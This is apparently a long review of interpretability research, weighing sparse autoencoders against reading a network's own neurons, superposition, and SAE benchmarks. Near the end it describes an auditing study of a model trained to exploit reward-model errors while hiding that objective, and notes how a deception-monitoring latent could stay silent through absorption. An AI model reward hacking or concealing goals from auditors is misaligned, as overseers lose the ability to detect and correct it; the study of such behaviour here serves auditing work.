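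The sharpest negative results on SAEs came from people who had put a lot of work into them, which is hard to reconcile with blind loyalty. These researchers knew how to train good SAEs and had a reason to give them a fair chance, so their results are more convincing than an outsider's would have been. But this also means that the field depended on its own enthusiasts to discover the problems with SAEs.

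Richard Ngo replied to Charbel-Raphaël that the uses of a breakthrough are hard to foresee, and called interpretability the "clear best bet" for a principled understanding of deep learning. The language researcher Christopher Potts also defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), writing that success stories were increasing fast even as responses from outside ranged from scepticism to dismissal. He was writing for a meeting that Anthropic had co-organised. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that a critic like Charbel-Raphaël has the difficult task of showing that interpretability makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures.

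### A reasonable bet, and too many people making it

SAEs could have been a reasonable bet in 2023 even if too many people made that bet, but the dispute conflates the two questions.

Suppose there are five approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of working, and 20 people are enough to test one properly. If 100 people all work on the same approach, the chance of success is still 10%. If they divide evenly among the five, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Each person in the crowded approach chose one as promising as any other, but the group would have done better to divide. The example assumes that the other 80 people add nothing. The disagreement over concentrated effort is really about this assumption, which someone who thinks SAEs needed a large community to fix their flaws would reject.

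On the first question, the evidence favours the researchers who chose to work on SAEs. They had a well-defined problem, a method that produced latents people could name, and no proof that it would fail. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is a reason to expect incomplete explanations, but nobody in 2023 could have used it to predict how useful an incomplete explanation would be. Even Casper wrote in 2024 that SAE research was not "entirely misguided".

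The critics have a stronger case on the second question, at least for newcomers. The organisers of ARENA and MATS both decided, before the main negative results on SAEs, that interpretability was taking too large a share of their programmes. Ngo, who was defending the field, agreed after seeing Charbel-Raphaël's figures that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight. But these figures cover interpretability as a whole, and most of them predate the SAE boom. They show that a large share of beginners chose interpretability, but not how many of them should have worked on something else, or how many came because of Anthropic.

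## The case for reading the network's own neurons

Most critics of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) accept that a network's own neurons are too tangled to read, which is the problem SAEs were meant to solve. Nick Cammarata helped establish that problem as a co-author of *Zoom In*. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that it was largely a misunderstanding. He claims that researchers misread the founding examples of superposition, and that they can study neurons and circuits directly. If he is right, the difficulty that led the field to SAEs came mostly from weak tools and badly designed networks.

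Cammarata accepts that a neuron can respond to several things, but he thinks neurons group them for reasons that people can follow. Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron might combine cats and cars just because the two rarely interfere with each other. Many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so knowing that a neuron responds to cats barely helps predict what else it responds to.

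### Two founding examples, examined again

The best-known polysemantic neuron is the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata now believes that it detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all raise its output. Wheels, balls and round faces lower it.

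The mistake could have come from relying on images generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The network's training set contains many cats and dogs, so adding whiskers or fur was often an easy way to raise a neuron's output, and people who saw the result thought of an animal. Cammarata's team constrained the generated images to activate the network as real photographs do, and also looked at what lowers a neuron's output most.

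The other example is a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. *Zoom In* used this circuit to introduce superposition.

That explanation requires a later neuron to combine the outputs of the dog neurons in a way that recovers "car". Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this. He reports that his team used AI agents to trace and cut the connections, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as the front of a car or a dog's face. The signal then goes to both the car circuit and the dog circuit. The generated images had shown only dogs because the training set has far more dogs than cars.

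This is a good reason to stop citing the circuit as evidence. Cammarata adds that he never saw another one and knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. But the case for superposition never depended on that circuit alone. Probing experiments on language models have also found apparent cases of superposition, and *Toy Models* gave a theoretical reason to expect them.

### What happens when an image network has less room

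Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow. Since 2014, engineers have changed the design of image networks to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata applied such changes without altering the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. He takes this as evidence against superposition, because under superposition a network short of neurons should have packed unrelated things into the same neuron.

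高 describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He chose this layer because the model has no residual stream there, so information can't bypass it. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

These results show that a shortage of neurons doesn't automatically make the neurons unreadable. They are weaker evidence against superposition itself. Anthropic's toy networks had sometimes blended strongly correlated features when space was short. A single neuron for many kinds of car looks like such a blend, so a defender of superposition could have predicted it. The theory also predicts superposition mainly among rare features, and curves are among the most common things in photographs. A layer that has to store thousands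 of rare facts would be a better place to look for it.

An image classifier trained on 1,000 categories also needs far fewer concepts than a language model, so the evidence from language models matters more.

### How a neuron gets from "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern, extends to related patterns, and then extends to patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The first and last would seem unrelated to someone who hadn't seen the middle step.

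He first described the idea in a 2021 paper on image models, before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has now watched them, and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Even in the original InceptionV1 architecture, the least legible neurons he could find were growing into neighbouring territory.

People can find a link between almost any two concepts, so they may see coherence in a neuron where there is none. 高 illustrates this with a neuron whose chain of concepts starts with rapeseed flowers, extends to yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and ends with broccoli. If that neuron counts as coherent, almost any combination of concepts would too.

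A training history is better evidence than a plausible story, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order. As a control, researchers could also mix real neurons with fake ones, each made by combining the functions of two random neurons, and ask people to explain them without knowing which are real. If people can explain the fakes nearly as often as the real neurons, their explanations are weak evidence.

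### Nine in ten neuron poles

Neurons had done very badly in Anthropic's 2023 ratings, and OpenAI's automated project of the same year, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, gave very different results:

| What the neuron pole does | Estimated share |
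|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's output. Neurons in recent language models have two poles because each one multiplies two readings of its input x:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into nearly zero. The first factor, which works as a gate, is about 2.9 when g · x is 3. The neuron then outputs about 5.7 if u · x is 2, and about −5.7 if u · x is −2. A positive output adds the neuron's fixed vector to the residual stream and a negative output subtracts it, so positive and negative outputs can have different effects.

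Counting poles is reasonable for this kind of neuron, but it makes the results look cleaner, because a neuron with two functions, one on each side, counts as two clean poles. The 90% therefore can't be compared directly with the 1.7%, which came from a different model, different tools and a different definition.

The figures also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. Suppose the neuron for the Titanic outputs 10 for the ship, 3 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines. Only the ship counts at a threshold of 5, but all three count at 0.5. Cammarata says lower thresholds mostly add related things, as in this case, and don't often make a neuron incomprehensible. Researchers also have to decide whether to set the threshold as a percentile, which counts the same share of tokens for every neuron, or as a fraction of each neuron's strongest output.

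Errors in the tools can also lower the figures by making neurons look more mixed than they are. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated but turned out to come just before the word "boat". The tool missed this because it covered only earlier words. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, he estimated that about 97% of the neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but he kept one because early reviewers felt unanchored without it. The 90% figure is best treated as a rough estimate from someone who already believed the conclusion.

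### Goodfire's technical paper

Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata's at Goodfire published a more systematic study on 10 November. They used another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts. The researchers tested three ways in which neurons could have failed as units of analysis.

Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% of its positive values and the bottom 3% of its negative ones. The team also tested the effect of removing weaker activations. For each token in each layer, they kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

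To check whether a neuron might have too many roles to describe, the team traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

**Descriptions might not predict anything.** AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. A second model then used the descriptions in three tests:

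1. It could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
2. It predicted the neuron's output token by token. When the team removed a neuron and put these predictions in its place at high activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitute could repair.
3. It wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

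The 95% result is the least impressive, because random text is easy to rule out. A description such as "American states" could pass this test even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. The second test is stricter, since a vague description would predict activity on the wrong tokens. The third is also strong evidence, because the description has to work on text that wasn't used to write it. The paper claims less than the essay's title does, and says that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

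In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already used MLP neurons to trace circuits, and reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. This matters because sparsity had been one of the main attractions of SAEs.

The most detailed reply to Goodfire concerned the 92.2%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group called inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for a single token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary models,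 by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

The group also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out the shared expert, a block of neurons that processes every token. When the group included it, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12%, which is still sparse. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

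So Goodfire's basic finding holds, but a sparse explanation can still be complicated. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to explain one word, even if every neuron has a perfect label. Researchers would still need software to pick out the few that matter for a given question, as they do with SAE latents.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different worry, that a good theory should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The post asked what texts Goodfire had used, and suggested testing the neurons on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It proposed a simple standard: an explanation should tell people more about the model's behaviour than they could learn by reading the prompt.

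### Useful without training, but usually worse than a classifier

Two weeks after Goodfire's paper, Jasmine Shone, of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Lisa Dunlap, of Anthropic, reached a similar view of neurons in two posts. In the first, they looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These prompts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention "John".

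They used this approach to answer three objections to studying neurons:

- **Neurons mix unrelated concepts.** A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- **Meanings change between layers.** When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But most of those neurons represented related concepts, so the fact was distributed and still readable.

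The first result is relevant to superposition. A neuron always adds or subtracts the same vector, so a neuron that contributed to two unrelated features should often affect both at once. But if a network spreads a feature over many neurons, each neuron's contribution might be too small to detect.

In the second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons by reading descriptions of them and the texts that activate them most, with help from a Claude agent or a similarity search. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents also fell short of such classifiers in Google DeepMind's test. Neurons did better at steering, where adding a neuron's output vector worked about as well as methods that need training.

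Comparing the neurons of finetuned models with those of the originals also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model. The paper used neurons to study "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods tested on cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it.

Neurons therefore offer no clear advantage over a classifier for someone with a good labelled dataset. Their advantage over SAEs is that they come with the model, so anyone who can run an open model can study them without first paying to train a dictionary.

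### Why readable neurons don't rule out superposition

The essay attracted a lot of attention. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while his company discussed buying or working with Goodfire. Newsroom America (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, found other researchers less enthusiastic. Christopher Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

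The main gap in the argument is that a network can also store features in combinations of neurons. Suppose a layer has 25 neurons, each of which outputs 1 when its own feature is present. The network could also store a rare extra feature by setting all 25 neurons to 0.2. A later neuron that multiplies each output by 0.2 and adds the results would get 25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1 when the extra feature is present, but only 0.2 when one of the ordinary features is, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases. A researcher who looked only at strong activations would correctly label all 25 neurons and miss the extra feature.

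Goodfire's experiment with weak activations partly addresses this, since it would have deleted such a feature. If models relied heavily on such features, the loss should have risen by more than 2.9%. But an average over ordinary text barely reflects rare features. If a feature matters for 1 token in 10,000, and deleting it raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005. For a model with an average loss of 2, that is less than a hundredth of the rise Goodfire saw. The uncertainty matters most for these rare features, because Anthropic's original argument for a complete list of features was about rare dangers.

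Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. Features may lie at right angles to each other but not line up with neurons, a network may represent them non-linearly, or it may not use separate features at all. In an experiment on the older image network AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, explained the network more completely than neurons did and were easier to understand. This fits the first explanation and counts against neurons as the best units, but it doesn't support superposition, because principal components are at right angles to each other and there are never more of them than neurons.

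Some people also defend superposition on theoretical grounds. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, written before Cammarata's essay, argues that a well-trained network with sparse features would be inefficient without superposition. Its author, who comes from mathematics, is surprised that single neurons ever match features. It is reasonable to expect superposition for this reason, but the argument has the same limit as the toy model. It shows what would be efficient under certain assumptions, and real training doesn't always find the efficient solution.

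*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that both sides may be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. In the MLP neurons, interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into parts yielded fewer working parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

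If Linsefors is right, the case for an SAE depends on where in the model researchers use it. Anthropic's first SAE split up MLP neurons, which might not have needed splitting. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet worked on the residual stream, where there is no reason to expect single entries to be meaningful, so researchers still need some method of finding directions.

### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

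A decisive test would need concepts that are rare, unrelated and known in advance. Researchers could add several thousand invented facts to a model's training text and control which ones are related and which ever appear together. They would train the model several times from different random starts, with MLP layers too narrow to give each fact its own neuron. The two accounts then make different predictions:

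| Question | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts share neurons? | Often unrelated ones that never appear together | Mostly related ones |
| Do the same facts share neurons after a new random start? | Often not, since many arrangements work equally well | Usually, since the relations stay the same |
| What happens when neurons run short? | The model still tells the facts apart by using combinations of neurons | The model confuses similar facts |

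To check the last row, researchers would have to change a combination while leaving every neuron's strong activations alone. If the model can then no longer recall one fact but still recalls the others, it was using the combination. Cammarata couldn't find a combination used this way in the car-and-dog circuit.

An easier version would use an existing model. Researchers could repeat Goodfire's deletion of weak activations and test whether the model can still reproduce thousands of obscure facts, instead of measuring the average loss. If it can, they would have much less reason to worry about what the neuron labels leave out. If it can no longer reproduce many of them but its ordinary predictions barely change, the neurons are readable, but a list of their main functions omits some of the information stored in the model.

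## Do sparse autoencoders find real features, and do they beat simpler methods?

If Cammarata is right, fewer people need sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but his results don't show how well SAEs work. That depends on two things that people often confuse: recovery (whether the latents match features the model uses) and usefulness (whether an SAE helps someone do a task better than a simpler method would).

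A method can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other. An SAE that recovered every feature could still lose to a linear probe, because someone with 500 labelled examples of one concept doesn't need a million other features. Latents that don't match real features could still help people search a model, much as roughly sorting documents into piles helps a reader.

Successful steering doesn't prove recovery either. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example based on work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues. A toy model outputs the sum of the second and third numbers in its activation. Prompt A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and prompt B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. A researcher takes the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) and sets B's position along it to match A's. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and the output becomes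 1, just as for A. The edit worked by changing the second number, which is zero for both prompts without the edit.

### Known features that the SAEs missed

Nobody has the true list of features for a real model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created synthetic data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. This gave the SAEs the right size and sparsity from the start, which nobody can ensure for a language model.

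| SAE design | Recovered when all features were equally common | Recovered when some were far rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When some features were more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so this usual measure of reconstruction did not reveal that three of them had missed over 90% of the features. The features they did find were nearly all among the most common, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use an SAE to check for rare dangers.

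The artificial data was probably more crowded than real activations. The number of features active at once was about a fifth of the number of dimensions. In the same researchers' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, the SAEs used 80 to 320 latents at a time, or 3% to 14% of that number. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features, and the other three designs rebuilt the activations in a different way.

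TopK's success isn't very reassuring, because the researchers had set the number of active features to the correct value. In the experiment Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, which had 128 known features, TopK's recovery collapsed when that number was set too high.

### How well a half-random SAE scores

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations, by comparing them with three versions that they had deliberately handicapped:

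- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent writes a random direction that never changes.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts out random and can turn by at most 37 degrees.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what each latent responds to are random. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions that the latents write.

The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Probing means identifying a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single latent. Causal editing means changing one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says Parisians speak French.

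| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs holds only if one picks the best baseline for each column, because no single baseline matched them in all three columns. Across several models and layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

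The word "random" also needs some care, because training can still put plenty of real structure into a soft-frozen SAE. A soft-frozen direction can consist of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a real feature at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity with that feature is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers partly answered this objection by tightening the limit until the learned part could be no more than about 0.3, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

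Interpretability scores were close too, at 0.88 for soft-frozen latents and 0.90 for trained ones. But these scores measure how well a description predicts when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen version trains its encoder freely. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. So the experiment is a strong argument against treating reconstruction or causal editing as proof that an SAE has recovered real features, but a weaker argument against interpretability scores. Korznikov and colleagues call it a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

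### Readable latents from a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations. Another language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents per SAE and used them to judge which tokens activate each latent. For the larger models, the descriptions predicted activations about as well in the random networks as in the trained ones. The gap was clearer for small models, which is consistent with Anthropic's 2023 finding that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

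One possible reason is that text already has sparse structure before any network processes it. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists how strongly each is present. A random weight matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions are now different, but the list z is the same and has only a few entries, so an SAE may be able to find them again. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the word "lion" had no consistent representation. The descriptions then did little better than guessing.

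In the random networks, however, the latents mostly responded to one token or a handful, while in the trained networks, those in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as one would expect of abstract features. The standard score didn't reflect this difference because a latent that detects only the word "lion" is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract latents are, and don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They also mention a chess experiment by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

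### Is there a single right dictionary?

Anthropic's plan to list every feature assumed that a definite list exists. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is complete, unique and made of parts that can't be broken down further. Their group included Sharkey, Bloom and Nanda, who had all helped to develop SAEs or spread their use.

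To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, they moved latents into it from a larger one. The smaller SAE had been missing something if its reconstruction improved, while a worse reconstruction meant the new latent duplicated what was already there. They trained SAEs of eight sizes on GPT-2. In the second smallest, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size, 98,304 latents.

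A larger SAE can also learn latents that are further from the model's true features. Suppose a model has three features for colours and three for shapes. A small SAE might learn these six, while a larger one might learn nine latents for the combinations, such as "blue square" and "red circle". Each object then activates one latent instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

To see whether real SAEs do something similar, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's 49,152 latents. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and because it has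 its own sparsity constraint, its parts may not be the true units.

Training an SAE doesn't produce a unique set of features. When Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained the same SAE from different random starts, only about 30% of the features recurred.

Leask and colleagues aren't sure that canonical units exist, and they advise people to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. This works for exploring a model, where either coarse or detailed features can be useful. It works much less well for enumerative safety, which requires a complete list of features, because no one could say what dictionary size would make the list complete. They studied only two fairly small models and no very large SAEs, but nothing in their results suggests that larger dictionaries would converge on a fixed set of features.

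### Why "begins with L" can miss "lion"

Sparsity also causes absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using latents for a word's first letter, which anyone can check.

Suppose a model represents "begins with L" along the direction (1, 0) and the animal lion along (0, 1). If we ignore everything else about the words, "lamp" has the activation (1, 0) and "lion" has (1, 1). The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. For "lion", both latents have a value of 1, so the values add up to 2.

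An SAE can score better on its training objective by keeping the general latent and changing the direction of the lion latent to (0.71, 0.71). With a value of 1.41, the lion latent then reconstructs (1, 1) by itself. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the number of active latents falls from two to one, and the sum of their values falls from 2 to 1.41. The encoder only has to keep the general latent off for "lion", which it can do by subtracting the second number from the first. This gives 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion".

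Someone who looks up the general latent will see it activate on "lamp", "letter" and "lung" and reasonably conclude that it detects words beginning with L. Its mistakes are all on L words where it stays off, which people rarely check. Editing also goes wrong, because deleting the general latent doesn't remove the L from "lion", and deleting the lion latent removes the first letter along with the animal.

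A linear probe avoids the problem because it can directly read the first number, which is 1 for both words. This may partly explain why a few SAE latents often do worse than a probe. Similarly, a safety monitor's deception latent could stay off during tax fraud because a tax fraud latent has absorbed it. Nobody has reported that case, but the training pressure would be the same.

In Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Researchers had hoped that larger dictionaries would capture the rare features smaller ones miss, but the usual step of enlarging the dictionary makes absorption worse.

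### Benchmarks that can't rank SAEs

Good measurement is therefore important, but the standard measurements are not very reliable. Chanin, who had worked on both SAEBench and the absorption study, audited six of SAEBench's tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

Two tests failed the audit badly. One measures how well deleting latents removes a false association from a classifier, such as the idea that all doctors are men. The other measures whether deleting latents damages the detection of one category without affecting others. At some settings, both scores fell as an SAE trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, the first test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs. That test is based on a technique Sam Marks helped to develop, which he had cited in defence of SAEs after Google DeepMind's results. The audit shows that the benchmark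 is unreliable, but not that the technique doesn't work.

The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. But when Chanin compared four similar SAEs, only 7 of 34 scores distinguished them with any confidence, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, reconstruction scores stayed high even though the SAEs missed most of the features.

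Noise also affects how to interpret the random baselines. On a Gemma 2 SAE, Chanin estimated that two single runs of the original one-latent probing test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to mean much. The gap between the trained SAE and the best random baseline was 0.03, averaged over three training runs. A small gap could mean that the random baseline is nearly as good as the trained SAE, or that the test can't detect the difference.

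Averages over latents cause a further problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents that contribute most to the total activation are less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate each other. In a typical SAE, the 10 most frequently active latents out of thousands supplied about 8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. These findings support Google DeepMind's advice to weight latents by how often they are active.

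### Acting on a concept people already have

Usefulness is easier to test, because researchers can compare results on a task. Google DeepMind's probing experiment covered only one concept. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at 113 datasets, mainly with the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, and concentrated on conditions where an SAE might help: few training examples, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. Plain logistic regression on the activations did better than probes on SAE latents in all three.

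They did find an apparent advantage for SAEs when a probe could use the whole text. But the SAE probe used each latent's highest value across all tokens, while the ordinary probe used only the last token and could miss a clue in the middle of a sentence. When they let the ordinary probe combine all the tokens too, much of the advantage disappeared.

Steering gave a similar result. In the 2025 benchmark AxBench, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested methods for making a model write about a chosen concept (steering) and for detecting the concept in text. Prompting was the best way to steer, and SAEs did worse on both tasks than simply taking the difference between average activations. Prompting is a demanding baseline because it takes so little effort, but it doesn't show what is inside the model.

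Language control is a good example because the score is easy to understand. CLaS-Bench, by Daniil Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), tests whether an edit makes Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying relevant to the question. The score is the harmonic mean of the two results, so a model that always uses the right language but gets half marks for relevance scores 67. Lamsiyah and colleagues report these averages over 32 languages:

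| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 84.5 |
| Editing neurons specific to a language | 80.1 |
| Asking in the prompt, in English | 67.7 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference between average SAE latents | 42.3 |

The plain direction scored twice as high as the SAE version of the same method. The researchers added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain the gap. But the two methods used different layers, and SAEs were available at only five, so the difference in layers may explain part of it. Simpler methods are also not all equally good. The probe scored low, which shows that a direction that detects a language well can be poor at producing it.

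The evidence on unlearning is more mixed. Eoin Farrell and colleagues (2024) tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models by suppressing the relevant latents. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for one model and 522 for the other. Suppressing a single latent could remove some knowledge with few side effects. But suppressing many at once to cover several topics had side effects at least as bad as those of an existing method that doesn't use SAEs.

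Later work got better results by first checking whether an input concerned the dangerous topic and suppressing the latents only if it did. The improvement may come as much from the check as from the SAE.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all these tests, the researchers knew in advance what they wanted to detect or change. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, and Nanda has argued the same. Someone who doesn't know what to look for can't label examples for a probe, but can read through a list of latents.

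The best-known example is the auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, which Amodei described in his essay. They taught a model about errors in the reward models that developers use in training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three discovered the hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, searching the training data and provoking the model into behaviour that gave the objective away. The fourth team failed to find it, but could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data.

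This is good evidence that SAEs can contribute to a realistic investigation. It doesn't show how much they contributed, because the three successful teams had several advantages over the fourth, and other methods also led to the answer. Four teams and one artificial model are too few to estimate how often an SAE would help.

The latents that separate names familiar to a model from unfamiliar ones are a cleaner case of discovery. Javier Ferrando and colleagues found them in Gemma 2 and showed that the same latents worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs, which makes it less likely that they only detected particular words. The SAEs were trained on the base model, yet steering with these latents also worked on the chat version. In later circuit work, Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress a default tendency to decline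 to answer.

Once a researcher has thought of a concept to look for, an SAE is no longer necessary. The researcher could, for example, list 500 real films and 500 invented ones and train a probe to separate them. So the same result can count in favour of using SAEs to find a concept and against using them to work with it afterwards.

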